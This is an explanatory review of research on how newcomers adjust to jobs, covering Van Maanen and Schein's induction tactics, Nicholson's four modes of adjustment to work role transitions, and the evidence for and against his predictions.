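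The disagreement over investiture may be partly about what the word means. Van Maanen and Schein had in mind a welcome that affirms an outlook the newcomer's colleagues lack, as when a firm tells the lawyer from the tenants' charity "we hired you because you see housing differently." Jones's questions about support are closer to measuring whether colleagues are kind, and kindness alone gives the newcomer a reason to fit in. Affirming the newcomer's outlook could encourage role innovation even if kindness alone discourages it.

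Combining all the practices into a single score causes a further problem. The 1979 proposition about content innovation includes three practices from Jones's institutionalized end (collective, formal and fixed) and two from his individualized end (random and disjunctive). An employer who used exactly these five practices would score near the middle, along with employers who had no consistent approach. Researchers who use a single score for induction therefore could not test the original propositions, even with a perfect measure of what newcomers changed.

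### Trying to change a job and succeeding

Jones's statements mix attempted changes with accomplished ones. In their 1996 study *Socialization tactics*, Ashforth and Saks refined the measure by separating attempted from actual role innovation. They surveyed business school graduates four months and ten months into new jobs. Graduates whose induction was more institutionalized reported less role innovation of both kinds.

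The separation matters because induction could reduce change in two ways. It might persuade newcomers that nothing needs changing, or it might leave them wanting change but unable to get their colleagues to accept it. An employer who wants more new ideas needs to know which is happening. A measure of actual change alone would miss a role innovator whose proposal the partners turned down, and it would depend on the partners as much as on the newcomer. But how far a proposal got does not show what it was meant to change, because content innovators can fail too.

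Ashforth and Saks also found that graduates who had a structured induction reported less stress and role confusion, more satisfaction and commitment, and less intention to quit, all good reasons for an employer to prefer one. Graduates with a more individualized induction rated their performance higher. The graduates reported all of this themselves, so confident people might have given flattering answers about both performance and innovation. The researchers also didn't decide who got which induction. Employers who want new ideas may both hire unusual people and leave them alone, in which case the induction itself might have had little effect.

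King and Sethi (1998) found the same pattern outside business schools in *The Impact of Socialization on the Role Adjustment of Information Systems Professionals*, which surveyed 160 newly hired information systems staff in five cities. Institutionalized induction was associated with a custodial orientation, and individualized induction with an innovative one. This makes it less likely that the earlier results reflect something peculiar to MBA graduates. But "innovative" was again a single category, which could include both a programmer who rewrites the payroll system in a better language and one who thinks the department should teach other staff to build their own systems instead of building systems for them.

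Some later researchers left this question out. King, Xia and colleagues (2005), in *Socialization and organizational outcomes of information technology professionals*, studied the same occupation but examined role conflict, role ambiguity, job satisfaction, commitment and intention to quit. *Newcomer adjustment during organizational socialization* (2007) combined results from 70 samples of newcomers, and its model of successful adjustment also omits changes to the job.

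### Questionnaires about innovation at work

As of 2026, there appears to be no established questionnaire that scores changes to a role's purpose separately from changes to its methods. West (1987), in *A measure of role innovation at work*, published an early scale for role innovation in the broad sense, covering both kinds of change. Researchers who study innovation among employees in general have also produced scales.

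de Jong and den Hartog (2010), in *Measuring Innovative Work Behaviour*, did divide innovation into parts. They started with a pilot survey of 81 research professionals and their supervisors, which gave them ten questions, and then tested these on a much larger sample. Their four proposed parts are exploring for ideas, generating them, championing them and putting them into practice. These are stages in the life of an idea, and an idea about purpose passes through the same stages as an idea about method. The lawyer with the drafting software and the lawyer who wants to represent tenants both have to think of something, win over the partners and make it work.

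*A short measure of innovative work behaviour as a dynamic, context-bound construct* (2020) instead treats innovation as a single dimension. Its items cover concrete work activities, including social and reflective ones, which should make the answers less vague. A single score may be enough for an employer who wants to know how much innovation occurs, but it cannot show whether people are improving a job or disputing its purpose.

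Some job crafting questionnaires come closer to measuring this. They have separate questions about changes to a person's tasks, to their relationships at work and to how they think about the work. The last is usually a change in what the job means to the person doing it, rather than in the job's purpose. For example, a hospital cleaner may come to see cleaning as part of healing the sick. This might make the cleaner happier and more careful, but the hospital would still expect the same work from this cleaner and the next. For role innovation, the cleaner would have to try to change what the hospital expects, perhaps by proposing that cleaners also sit with patients who have no visitors.

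### What an adequate measure would need

A better measure would begin before the newcomer starts the job. The manager with authority over the role would write down its purpose, and the researcher would keep this statement for later comparison. If researchers ask only at the end, people may misremember the original purpose. A lawyer who won the argument about tenants may remember the job as having always been about fair housing, and an employer who came to like the idea may remember having asked for it.

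Some months later, newcomers would answer separate sets of questions about the role's knowledge, strategy and mission. Each set would need its own score, and the scores would not be added together. For each change, newcomers would say whether they had only wanted it, had attempted it or had achieved it, and who first proposed it. The last answer would help identify newcomers who were only carrying out a change that management had already chosen.

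Newcomers may be poor judges of their own effect, so the researcher would also ask the manager and a colleague, neither of whom should see the newcomer's answers. Records could settle some disagreements. For example, if the housing team now represents tenants, its client list will show it. Only the newcomer can report private doubts, and a newcomer who fears losing the job may not do so unless the answers are confidential.

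Before using such a scale to test theories of induction, researchers would have to check that it distinguishes people who have improved a role's methods from people who have campaigned to change its purpose. They could give it to people with well-documented histories of one or the other and see whether the two groups' patterns of scores differed. This would be a much harder test than showing that answers to all the questions correlate, because answers about purpose and method could correlate simply because restless people change both.

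An employer with many recruits could then test the 1979 propositions properly. It could randomly assign some recruits to a shared course away from the job and others to learn individually from people already doing the work, while keeping its other practices the same. If Van Maanen and Schein were right, the first group should make more changes to methods and the second should make more attempts to change the job's purpose. The sample would have to be large to include enough role innovators, and the follow-up would probably have to last longer than the ten months in Ashforth and Saks's study. A new lawyer can install drafting software in a few weeks, but may need a year or two to understand the firm well enough to dispute whom it serves.

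## What does Nicholson's theory say about changing oneself and changing the job?

Nicholson (1984) argued that unfamiliar work changes the people who take it on, while freedom to decide how to do the work leads them to change the job. How much they change themselves or the job also depends on what they want, their previous work and how the employer inducts them. Van Maanen and Schein had explained newcomers' responses mainly by their induction, and Nicholson added the characteristics of the person and the work to that explanation.

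### Two directions of change

When a job and its holder don't fit, either can change. In personal development, the person changes to fit the role, gaining new skills and habits but also new values and a new sense of identity. In role development, the role changes to fit the person, whether in its hours, methods, goals or the people it involves.

In Nicholson's theory, "development" means change, whether or not it is an improvement. A prison officer who becomes harsher or more patient in the job has undergone personal development. A manager who hands the dull half of the job to an assistant has achieved role development.

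Ibarra (1999), in *Provisional selves*, points out that new roles call for new skills, attitudes and ways of dealing with people, so they may alter parts of a professional identity that had been stable. Drawing on Nicholson, Ibarra also describes adaptation as a negotiation in which people try to improve the fit between themselves and their surroundings.

Crossing the two kinds of change gives four modes of adjustment.

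| | The job changes little | The job changes a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **The person changes little** | Replication | Determination |
| **The person changes a lot** | Absorption | Exploration |

A payroll clerk who moves between two hospitals with the same software and pay scales will probably adjust through replication. The clerk has new colleagues and a new commute, but a year later neither the clerk nor the job has changed much.

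An airline pilot who moves from short flights in propeller aircraft to long-haul jets goes through absorption. The pilot spends weeks in a simulator, learns to manage fatigue across time zones and may come to think of short flights as a beginner's job. The airline and its regulator set the rules for flying the jet, so the job stays the same.

An experienced chef who takes over a restaurant kitchen and brings in the dishes, suppliers and shift patterns they already know is an example of what Nicholson calls determination. The kitchen changes a lot, but the chef cooks and manages much as before. Aryeequaye, Corneau and Duchscher (2025) note in their review of eleven transition theories, *Professional Role Transition in Nursing*, that people in this mode keep their identity in the new role.

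An example of exploration is a history teacher who becomes the education officer of a small museum, where the previous officer mostly booked school visits. The teacher has to learn to handle fragile objects, write funding applications and hold the attention of visitors who can walk away. The teacher also changes the job, which now involves designing workshops and lending boxes of objects to schools.

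### Changed compared with what?

Aryeequaye and colleagues describe replication as reproducing old behaviour in a new role. This fits the payroll clerk, but the chef also reproduces old behaviour, and that changes the new kitchen. To tell replication from determination, one has to compare how the newcomer does the job with how people did it before, not with how the newcomer did their last job.

Wang (2014), in *Expatriate Adjustment*, shows how easily replication and determination can be confused. Wang studied 42 Taiwanese employees working in Britain and 18 of their locally hired colleagues, and divided the Taiwanese staff into visitors and explorers. The visitors typically came for a fixed term without their families, often to work in banking or transport, and had limited contact with local people. Wang calls their adjustment to work replication but describes it as low personal and high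 role development, which Nicholson calls determination. The confusion is understandable, because someone who works in Britain exactly as they did in Taiwan is repeating their old job but may also be changing the British one.

*Transitions into newly created jobs* (1987), a study of 2,304 British managers, found that between 34 and 50 per cent of their moves were into jobs that nobody had held before. A manager in such a job can still develop the role by departing from what its creator had in mind, but researchers can't usefully ask how the job has changed since the last person left.

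### Why novelty changes people and discretion changes jobs

Novelty is the degree to which a role requires skills and knowledge the newcomer has not used before. A newcomer whose existing skills cover the work can do it almost at once and has little reason to change, but one who lacks the necessary skills has to learn them or fail. More novelty should therefore lead to more personal development.

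Discretion is how far people can decide the tasks, methods and goals of their role. A chef can switch to a different fish supplier, but a pilot cannot simply change the landing procedure. More discretion should therefore lead to more role development.

Together, these predictions account for the four moves. The payroll clerk faces little novelty and has little discretion. The pilot faces a lot of novelty but has little discretion, while the chef faces little novelty but has a lot of discretion. The museum's education officer has a lot of both.

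How new a job is depends partly on who takes it. Long-haul flying is new to the propeller pilot but routine for a pilot from a rival airline. Aryeequaye and colleagues appear to reverse Nicholson's prediction that new demands lead to personal change, since they link personal development to jobs where earlier experience remains relevant. That is hard to reconcile with Nicholson's reasoning, in which the propeller pilot changes because earlier experience is not enough.

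Novelty forces people to change themselves, but discretion usually just allows them to change the job. A chef who is free to choose the menu, for example, can keep the old one. Novelty should therefore predict personal change more reliably than discretion predicts changes to the job, except where a job leaves so much undefined that the holder has to decide what to do. A manager who starts a new post with a title and no instructions can hardly leave the job as it was. However, when Black and a colleague studied new hires, neither novelty nor discretion had much effect on how they adjusted.

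Novelty may also hinder role development. An education officer who is still learning to handle Roman pots is not ready to redesign the museum's teaching. In the theory, newcomers can still change both themselves and the job a great deal, which is easier to believe if the two changes happen at different times.

Nicholson and West added a cycle of stages to the theory in 1990, which Aryeequaye and colleagues summarize. People prepare for a move, encounter the new job and compare it with what they expected, adjust to it, and then reach a stable period. The four modes describe the adjustment stage, which may take many months.

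Judy Duchscher, one of the reviewers, has a theory of newly graduated nurses that suggests how the mode could shift during that time. For the first three or four months, these nurses concentrate on learning and completing their tasks. After about four months, their attention moves from themselves to the workplace, and they begin to notice its inconsistencies. A researcher who visited in the third month would see absorption, but would see exploration on returning at the end of the year if some of the nurses had acted on what they noticed.

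### The person, the previous job and the induction

Nicholson attributed some of the differences in how people respond to the same job to two desires, one for feedback and one for control. People with a strong desire for feedback want to know how they are doing, so they find out sooner where they fall short of what others expect. Nicholson therefore expected them to change themselves more. He expected people with a strong desire for control to change the job more, because they want to shape their surroundings. Someone can have both desires or neither.

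The previous job also determines how much of the new one is novel, and it probably affects what people want. A chef who has chosen menus for ten years will expect to keep choosing them, while one who has always followed head office's recipes may not think to ask for that choice. In line with this, *Role innovation in the world of work* found that managers' innovation in earlier jobs helped to predict their innovation in later ones.

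Nicholson used some of Van Maanen and Schein's practices for induction. According to Aryeequaye and colleagues, learning in cumulative steps, having role models and divestiture (stripping away the identity a newcomer brings) favour personal development. Learning in no set order, having no role models and investiture (affirming that identity) favour role development.

| Influence | Favours change in the person | Favours change in the job |
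|---|---|---|
| The work | Much of it is new to the newcomer | The newcomer can decide much of it |
| The newcomer's desires | Strong desire for feedback | Strong desire for control |
| The induction | Cumulative steps, role models, divestiture | No set order, no role models, investiture |

The theory predicts replication if neither column describes a newcomer's situation, absorption if only the middle column does, determination if only the right-hand column does, and exploration if both do. The table has no row for the previous job because that job acts through the novelty of the work and the newcomer's desires.

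The induction row closely resembles Van Maanen and Schein's 1979 predictions. Its middle column contains three of the four practices they linked to custodianship, and its right-hand column contains three of the five they linked to role innovation. But the row leaves out whether newcomers train in a group and whether they train away from the job, two choices that had helped to distinguish content innovation from role innovation.

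The row for the work suggests another explanation for the finding that loosely structured induction goes with more innovation. Employers probably give loose inductions mainly to people whose jobs carry a lot of discretion. A consultancy might let a new graduate advise clients with hardly any formal training, while a bank that hires the same graduate to approve loans by a fixed formula would train them thoroughly. If the consultant went on to change the job more, the cause might be the greater discretion, in which case a bank that copied the consultancy's induction without relaxing its formula would gain nothing. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare people with the same discretion but different inductions.

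### A chef who cannot choose the menu

The influences in the table can conflict. For example, the chef might leave the restaurant to run the kitchen in one branch of a large chain, where head office chooses the recipes, suppliers and portion sizes. The chef can already cook everything on the menu and has little freedom to change the work. Because the job is neither new nor flexible, the theory predicts replication. But the chef has a strong desire for control and little desire for feedback, which point to determination.

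The chef wants to change the menu but may not have the authority to do so. In the first few months, the job will most likely stay nearly as it was, which looks like replication from outside. The payroll clerk is in the same mode, so the label doesn't distinguish the miserable chef from a clerk who may be perfectly content.

The frustration may still lead the chef to use what little discretion there is, perhaps by reorganizing the shifts or teaching the junior cooks to make sauces that aren't on the menu. This would be role development on a small scale. A bolder chef might try to get more discretion, for instance by asking head office to allow one local dish a week. If head office agreed and the dish sold well, both the job and the limits on changing it further would have changed.

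Many chefs would resign instead. A chef who stayed might stop caring who chose the menu after a year or two. That would also be personal development, although almost nothing about the work was new. A mismatch can therefore change people in a way that novelty alone would not predict.

The theory gives the direction of each influence but not its relative strength, so it cannot predict which of these will happen. It can still help identify where problems might arise. For example, *Mismatches in work role transitions* examined student nurses, who can decide little about their work, however much they want control.

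Other mismatches cause less friction and may go unnoticed. A payroll clerk who is promoted to redesign the whole pay system, but would much rather have instructions, may just keep the old system going, so the employer loses some ideas. A surgeon who begins operating with a robot, but has little desire for feedback, may be slow to discover that colleagues' patients recover faster. The surgeon's patients suffer because the work required the surgeon to change, and the surgeon did not look for the information that would have prompted it.

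### How much a job changes and what it is for

Role development is the extent to which a person changes their job. The changes can be anything from a new timetable to new goals, so a high level of role development doesn't necessarily mean that the job has a new purpose.

For example, two experienced librarians might take similar posts at different schools, where the librarian's job is to supply pupils with the books their courses require. One introduces self-service lending and orders books from teachers' lesson plans before any pupil asks for them. The other thinks a school library should make children enjoy reading, and persuades the head teacher to let it concentrate on novels and comics. In Nicholson's terms, both are cases of determination, because neither librarian has had to learn much and both have changed the job a great deal. In Schein's terms, the first is a content innovator and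 the second a role innovator.

The next table combines the two theories. Some of its examples involve a former bookseller, for whom much of a school librarian's work is new. A dash marks a combination that the definitions rule out.

| Mode | Custodianship | Content innovation | Role innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replication | An experienced librarian runs the library as the last one did | – | An experienced librarian campaigns to put enjoyment first, but the school refuses and little changes |
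| Absorption | A former bookseller learns to catalogue and to manage noisy children, and runs the library as the last librarian did | – | A former bookseller campaigns to put enjoyment first, fails, and learns to run a library for coursework |
| Determination | – | An experienced librarian introduces self-service lending | An experienced librarian persuades the school to put enjoyment first |
| Exploration | – | A former bookseller learns to catalogue, then replaces the paper catalogue with a searchable one | A former bookseller learns the work and persuades the school to put enjoyment first |

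By definition, custodians do little role development. Content innovators change the methods, so they don't belong in the two modes where the job hardly changes, unless the improvement is very small.

Role innovators can appear in every row, because Schein's definition requires only an attempt to change the role's purpose, whereas role development requires the role to change. A researcher who measured only personal and role development would therefore group a role innovator whose attempt failed with the custodians, even if the innovator had spent a year arguing with the head teacher.

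Nicholson's prediction about discretion would be more informative about purpose if researchers measured discretion over a job's purpose separately from discretion over its methods. A school librarian, for example, may have complete freedom over how to lend books but none over what the library is for. Such a librarian can become a content innovator without asking anyone, but would need the head teacher's consent to become a role innovator. Many skilled jobs are probably like this. A single score for discretion would put Epstein's engineers near the top of the scale, although their freedom may have covered only their methods.

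### The two meanings of "role innovation"

Researchers who tested Nicholson's theory often called changes to the job "role innovation", the term that Van Maanen and Schein had reserved for attempts to change the job's purpose. *Innovations and personal change* (1995), for example, followed 121 British employees through a relocation to test Nicholson's hypotheses about how people adjust. Its measures included personal change and role innovation, which correspond to his two kinds of development.

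This is role innovation in West's broad sense, which includes both the librarian with the self-service machine and the librarian who changed what the library is for. The term is a reasonable name for role development, but it causes difficulty when someone applies a finding from one literature to the other.

West found, for instance, that managers with more discretion reported more role innovation. The extra innovation might all have been better ways to reach the same targets, so the finding doesn't show that employees who get more freedom will start to question what their jobs are for. A reader who knows only Schein's meaning of "role innovation" could misread it that way.

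West seems to have seen the need for finer categories, because *Role innovation in the world of work* ends by recommending typologies of role innovation. Schein's distinction between methods and purpose, already well known by then, is one candidate. A finding about "role innovation" from this line of research is best read as being about role development unless the researchers asked specifically about purpose.

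Job crafting, which Amy Wrzesniewski and Jane Dutton introduced in 2001, raises a similar problem. Unlike the changes in Nicholson's theory, it doesn't depend on a transition, so someone who has held the same job for twenty years can do it. *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (2026) distinguishes task and relational crafting, which resemble role development, from cognitive crafting, which is closer to personal development. *Generative AI & Changing Work* (2025) separates approach crafting, in which people create opportunities that suit their strengths and goals, from avoidance crafting, in which they try to reduce the bad effects of work. A librarian who starts a book club because they are good at talking to teenagers is doing approach crafting, while one who arranges never to work with a difficult colleague is doing avoidance crafting. Both have crafted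 their jobs, but the library's purpose may not have changed.

### What happens to a newcomer's doubts

For people who join an organization while doubting what it does, the personal side of Nicholson's theory matters as much as the job side, because personal development can change values and identity. In absorption and exploration, where the person changes, the doubt may change too.

People can learn new skills without adopting their organization's views. A pilot can master a new jet and still think the airline cuts corners on maintenance. But newcomers who face a lot of novel work depend on colleagues to show them how to do it, and colleagues tend to teach their assumptions about the work along with the technique. Asking for feedback may strengthen the effect, because managers usually judge performance by the organization's standards, and newcomers who ask most often will hear those standards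 most often.

A well-known example from nursing is Marlene Kramer's theory of reality shock, in which new nurses discover that the values they learned in nursing school conflict with those of the workplace. As Aryeequaye and colleagues summarize it, some turn their negative feelings on themselves, on the workplace or on the schools that "misled" them. At the other extreme, some embrace the workplace's norms completely and abandon their professional ideals. Their absorption extends to their values as well as their skills, and a ward manager might well see it as successful adjustment.

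In determination, the person changes the job but stays largely the same, so the doubt probably remains too. A safety researcher who has spent years testing AI models for dangerous abilities at a university could do similar tests at an AI company without learning much from the new colleagues. With enough freedom to choose the tests, the researcher could change the job while keeping an outsider's view of the company. Someone who came from philosophy or grant-making and had to learn how the company trains its models would probably change more. Joe Carlsmith's move to Anthropic was probably closer to the second case, although his earlier work on AI risk would have made part of the new job familiar.

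People who replicate also tend to keep their doubts, but they leave the job unchanged. A researcher who runs the same tests in the same way as the last person may remain sceptical for years without the scepticism affecting anyone's work.

A doubt that survives may still be wrong, since someone who learns little about an organization may go on believing something false about it. Someone who changes a great deal may have given up a doubt for good reasons. The mode of adjustment shows only how much the person changed. A doubter could get better evidence by writing down, before the first day, the doubt and the facts that would remove it. If the doubt is gone a year later and none of those facts has turned up, the new surroundings are a likely explanation.

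## How well do Nicholson's predictions match the evidence?

Nicholson's predictions match the evidence fairly well for British managers but rather badly for new hires. Managers with more discretion over their work innovated more, as he expected, but a study of new hires found that neither discretion nor novelty made much difference. Researchers have tested the theory directly only a few times, mostly with questionnaires, and the most favourable results come from Nicholson and his collaborators.

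### Managers with room to change their jobs

Michael West, a close collaborator of Nicholson, studied 1,700 managers in *Role innovation in the world of work*. He looked at how much their reported innovation changed after they moved to a new job, and whether their self-image and the job's requirements predicted the change.

Discretion consistently predicted innovation, which supports Nicholson. West took account of how much the managers had innovated before, so the result is unlikely to come only from habitual innovators choosing jobs with a lot of freedom.

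The other consistent predictor was growth needs, the desire to learn and develop through work. This fits the theory less well, because Nicholson's two desires were for feedback and control. A sales manager who hopes to learn about product design may start inviting engineers to client meetings without particularly wanting more control. West concluded that the theory needed to include more social and motivational factors.

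Managers who innovated more also tended to be more satisfied and to report more personal change. West suggested that the chance to innovate contributes to well-being, and that people who take it are also good at adapting themselves. Nicholson's theory attributes personal change to novelty and innovation to discretion, so the two kinds of change should be correlated only when novelty and discretion are. This will often be the case for managers, since a promotion usually brings both unfamiliar work and more authority.

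Promotions also make it hard to say why people are happier after a move. In *The outcomes of job change*, West and Nicholson (1989) followed 1,100 managers. Those who changed jobs saw more opportunities for growth and better material rewards, while those who stayed saw their opportunities shrink. People who were promoted or joined a new employer seemed to benefit most. Some of the satisfaction that West linked to innovation may therefore have come from better pay and prospects.

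*Managerial Job Change* (Nicholson and West, 1988) places this research in a wider account of how often middle and senior managers move, how organizations handle the moves, and how women's experience differs from men's. It describes these managers as one of the most influential groups in society. That makes them a favourable group for testing a theory about freedom to reshape one's job, and the results may not apply to people with less influence.

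### Jobs that nobody had held before

Nicholson's theory predicts that a newly created job will lead to exploration, because much of the work is unfamiliar and nobody has settled how to do it. For *Transitions into newly created jobs*, West, Nicholson and Anne Rees followed up 1,100 of the managers they had surveyed to see how such moves turned out.

How satisfied these managers were and how much they changed were related to the organization's culture, the features of the work, where the managers got their information about the role, and their anxiety before the move, self-image, motivation and commitment. The move alone did not determine either outcome. These findings generally supported Nicholson's predictions about job demands and personal characteristics.

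West and his colleagues also compared two models of how people respond to a radical job change. In a stress-coping model, the new job is a threat, and people adjust to get back to normal. In a growth model, they use the job to develop. The researchers thought that growth models applied more widely. For example, a manager who sets up a company's first export office may sleep badly for a month but end the year with new skills and a job that suits them.

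Research on new jobs suggests that the theory's concept of discretion needs refining. In *Shaping and Being Shaped*, Sandhu and Kulik (2019) used interviews, documents and observation to study sustainability managers in 21 organizations in India and Australia, where the role was still taking shape. The organization's structure affected how much discretion the managers had, but how they used it also shaped the structure. Nicholson treated discretion mainly as a feature of the job that newcomers find when they arrive. In a new job, newcomers may have created some of that discretion themselves by the time a researcher measures it.

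Based on this research, Sandhu advises employers to exempt people in new roles from the usual bureaucracy for a while, so that they can experiment. The employer can then work out how tightly to control the roles. A manager who joined during the exemption would have far more influence over the job than one who took the same post three years later.

### Wanting control where there is little to be had

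Unlike managers, student nurses have little say in what they do. Michael West and Ruth Rushton studied 145 of them in *Mismatches in work role transitions*. Students with a strong desire for control were still more likely than the others to innovate, as Nicholson predicted, but they also reported more surprise, emotional frustration and personal change.

West and Rushton suggested that a mismatch pushes people to change themselves and to try to change the job, but that having little discretion hinders them, so they become frustrated and think about leaving. The nurses' results suggest that someone in this position, such as a chef who cannot choose the menu, would at least try to change something before resigning. The results may also understate the frustration, because the students were at different stages of training and any who had already left the course would not have been surveyed.

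The personal change does not fit well with Nicholson's theory, which linked it to the desire for feedback rather than the desire for control. One explanation is that students who cannot change the ward change their expectations instead. Another is that people who want control learn the work quickly because competence will earn them more freedom. For example, a student nurse trusted with a difficult dressing may soon get to decide when to do it.

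In *Innovations and personal change*, Anthony Munton and West studied 121 employees at three points during a relocation. Their statistical models allowed learning a job and changing it to influence each other, which is sensible because learning may help someone to change a job, and changing it may require more learning. The results were generally consistent with the theory, but self-esteem also affected how people adjusted, even after the researchers accounted for the characteristics of the job. Someone with low self-esteem might have the freedom to redesign a job, and want to, but assume that their ideas are not good enough. Together with West's finding about growth needs, this suggests that Nicholson's theory should include more personal characteristics than its two desires.

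### Graduates and other new hires

Ashforth and Saks tested the theory in a 1995 study of business graduates, separate from their later paper on induction. They surveyed 295 graduates after four months in their new jobs and 223 after ten months, and found mixed support. About a quarter of the graduates dropped out of the study between the two surveys. If those whose jobs suited them least were the most likely to drop out, the study lost some of its best evidence on mismatches.

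Ashforth and Saks (1996) linked structured induction to less role innovation, which gives Nicholson's theory some indirect support. He expected two features of a loose induction, the lack of a set order and of role models, to favour changes to the job. He also expected investiture to favour such changes, but the usual questionnaire counts it as part of a structured induction. A single score for induction therefore matches the direction of his first two predictions but reverses the third.

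The least favourable results come from a 1995 study by Black and Susan Ashford, which examined the work, the newcomers' desires and their induction together. The table compares their findings with Nicholson's predictions.

| Influence | Nicholson expected it to affect | Black and Ashford found it affected |
|---|---|---|
| Discretion | The job | Neither, to any great extent |
| Novelty | The person | Neither, to any great extent |
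| Desire for control | The job | The person |
| Desire for feedback | The person | The person |
| Whether induction affirms or strips away identity | Both, in opposite directions | The person |
| Whether progress has a fixed timetable | No prediction | The job |

Of the first four influences, only the desire for feedback had the effect Nicholson expected. The desire for control was associated with personal change, as it had been among the student nurses, so this result is less likely to be peculiar to one sample. Only the timetable affected changes to the job. Van Maanen and Schein had considered it important, but Nicholson had left it out. Black and Ashford concluded that the theory's variables may predict only moderately well how new hires adjust.

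### Why managers and new hires gave different answers

The simplest explanation is that new hires differ less from one another than managers do in how much they can decide. A survey of managers might include both a factory director and an office supervisor who has to follow set rules. Most graduate trainees have bosses who check their work, and almost everything is new to all of them. If discretion and novelty vary little within a study, neither can explain much of the difference between the people in it.

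An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose each extra point of discretion, on a seven-point scale, raises a person's job change score by half a point, and other influences add variation with a standard deviation of one point. If the managers' discretion has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, its correlation with job change will be 0.6. If the graduates' discretion has a standard deviation of half a point, the correlation will be about 0.24. Discretion has the same effect on both groups, but a study of 60 graduates would fail to detect it slightly more than half the time.

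This cannot be the whole explanation, because the student nurses had little discretion and those who wanted control still innovated more. What the researchers counted as innovation may also matter. West and Rushton wrote of *attempted* role innovation, whereas Black and Ashford were interested in changing the job as a way of adjusting to it. A newcomer with no authority can make many attempts without changing the job.

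Experience probably makes a difference too. *Coping With a New Job* (Brett, 1983) compared new hires with people changing jobs. The job changers tried harder to control and change their situation, while the new hires sought more help and social support. The two groups didn't differ systematically in their use of palliative coping, or easing the strain without dealing with its cause. After three or four jobs, most people have some idea which parts of a job are open to negotiation, but a graduate who has never worked full-time may not.

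Researchers may also have measured too early to see what new hires would eventually change. *How long are newcomers new in different occupations?* reports that there is little theory or data on how long socialization lasts. Thomas's (1999) doctoral thesis on newcomers to the British Army and a professional services firm cites research in which most adjustment happened soon after people joined. But that research was mainly about attitudes and learning, and newcomers may well take longer to change the job itself.

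Thomas also notes that when newcomers answer the same question twice, their understanding of the question or the scale may have changed as they learned the job. Suppose a trainee auditor reorganizes the team's files and, after four months, rates how much this changed the job as 6 out of 7. By the tenth month, the trainee has watched a colleague redesign the whole audit and rates the same reorganization as 3. A researcher comparing the scores might conclude that the trainee's influence had halved, although the new filing system is still in use.

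Self-reports could instead exaggerate the link between managers' freedom and their innovation. A manager who likes to feel in charge may report a lot of both, even if a colleague would disagree. Comparing each manager's answers over time reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since a job move might make a manager more confident and so raise both ratings.

West wrote or co-wrote all four studies that broadly supported the theory, and several of the papers on managers appear to draw on the same large survey, so they are not independent confirmations. Of the two tests by other researchers, one found mixed support and the other found poor support. Those researchers also studied different kinds of people, so nobody can tell how much of the disagreement is due to the samples and how much to each team's measurement choices. A test of experienced managers by an outside team would help separate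 the two.

### Research since 2000

No one appears to have run that test. Researchers still use Nicholson's four modes, but more often to describe a transition, as Wang did with Taiwanese employees in Britain, than to check his predictions. Most research on newcomers, including *Newcomer adjustment during organizational socialization*, is about how well people settle in, which they can do without changing either the job or themselves.

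Research on people sent to work abroad keeps the ideas of discretion and novelty but often measures how well people have adjusted rather than how much they or their jobs have changed. In an early study, Black found that discretion influenced how American managers adjusted to their work in Japan. *Work role and work adjustment in emerging markets* (2011), based on 113 Germans posted to Russia and Central and Eastern Europe, did not confirm that flexible roles make adjustment easier or that novel roles make it harder. *Measuring work-role transitions*, a survey of 323 foreign hotel staff in Malaysia, even linked more novelty to better adjustment.

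These results conflict, but they aren't evidence for or against Nicholson's predictions, because someone can change a great deal while still feeling out of place. Learning how things work in Malaysia might raise the adjustment score of a hotel manager who enjoys it and lower the score of a colleague who hates it.

Personality psychologists have produced better evidence on whether work changes people. They usually measure the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. *Transactions between Big-5 personality traits and job characteristics across 20 years* (Holman and Hughes, 2021) used an American survey that questioned adults three times over two decades. People with consistently heavy workloads became more outgoing, curious and helpful, but discretion had no effect on any of the five traits.

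This is consistent with Nicholson, who expected discretion to lead to changes in the job and the demands of the work to lead to changes in the person. But workload, which Holman and Hughes define as the amount and difficulty of a person's tasks, is not the same as novelty. A warehouse worker who has to pack twice as many parcels has a heavier workload but nothing new to learn. An earlier study they cite, by Nieß and Zacher (2015), comes closer to a work role transition. It found that more open people were more likely to move up into management, and that they became even more open after the move. If so, a new role may strengthen traits that were already relatively strong in the people who took it.

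Holman and Hughes found much less evidence of people changing their jobs. Personality had little effect on later workload or discretion, except that more neurotic people later had more discretion, which few people would have guessed. Their survey was a crude way to detect such changes. It measured workload and discretion, with years between rounds, so it would have missed a manager who completely redesigned a job and then left it.

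Woods, Wille and colleagues (2019), in *The Influence of Work on Personality Trait Development*, propose a model that would revise the part of Nicholson's theory about personal change. They argue that work changes personality in two ways, depending on how well a person's traits suit its demands. A shy person who takes a job serving customers has to act more outgoing, and with enough practice this behaviour may become a habit and eventually part of their personality. They expect a larger mismatch to create more pressure to change, which resembles Nicholson's prediction about novelty. In their model, a sociable person in the same job becomes more sociable, because using a trait every day strengthens it.

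Woods and colleagues propose a framework that challenges Nicholson's idea of replication, in which familiar work leaves people much as they were. Under their framework, a payroll clerk who moves between two nearly identical jobs may become steadily more careful and orderly. The change would be too slow to notice in the first year and would have little to do with the move. The framework is intended to guide future research and still needs direct tests.

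Nicholson's prediction about discretion may need a similar revision. Frese, Garst and Fay (2007) found, using four rounds of a long-term study in East Germany, that people's work and their initiative affect each other. People with more control and complexity in their work showed more initiative, and people who showed initiative went on to have more of both.

Nicholson's prediction that discretion leads to change in the job is therefore probably incomplete, because change can also affect how much discretion people have later. If the chef's one local dish sells well, head office may allow several more, and a survey in the first few months would miss most of the change. This feedback can also discourage change, as it may have done for the student nurses, whose early attempts to change things ended in frustration and left some thinking about leaving.

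## When do groups accept change proposed by a newcomer?

Groups are most willing to accept a newcomer's proposal when their current methods have just failed and they already see the newcomer as one of their own. In nearly every experiment, the researchers set the group's goal and the newcomer proposed a better way to reach it, so these findings apply only to content innovation. For changes to a job's purpose, we have to rely on two theories about how insiders get away with dissent, and there is less evidence for both.

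### Teams that had just failed

In an experiment published in 2004, Hoon-Seok Choi and John Levine asked teams of three to monitor planes in a simulated airspace. Some teams chose their own strategy, and the researchers assigned one to the others. After a shift, Choi and Levine told each team that it had either failed or succeeded. They then replaced one member with a newcomer, secretly working for the researchers, who suggested a new strategy.

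Newcomers had more influence on teams that had failed and on teams that had not chosen their strategy. A team that has succeeded has little reason to take a risk, and one that chose its own strategy would have to admit a mistake to change it. The nurse with the handover checklist would therefore have the best chance on a ward that has just had a bad handover and whose staff did not choose the current system.

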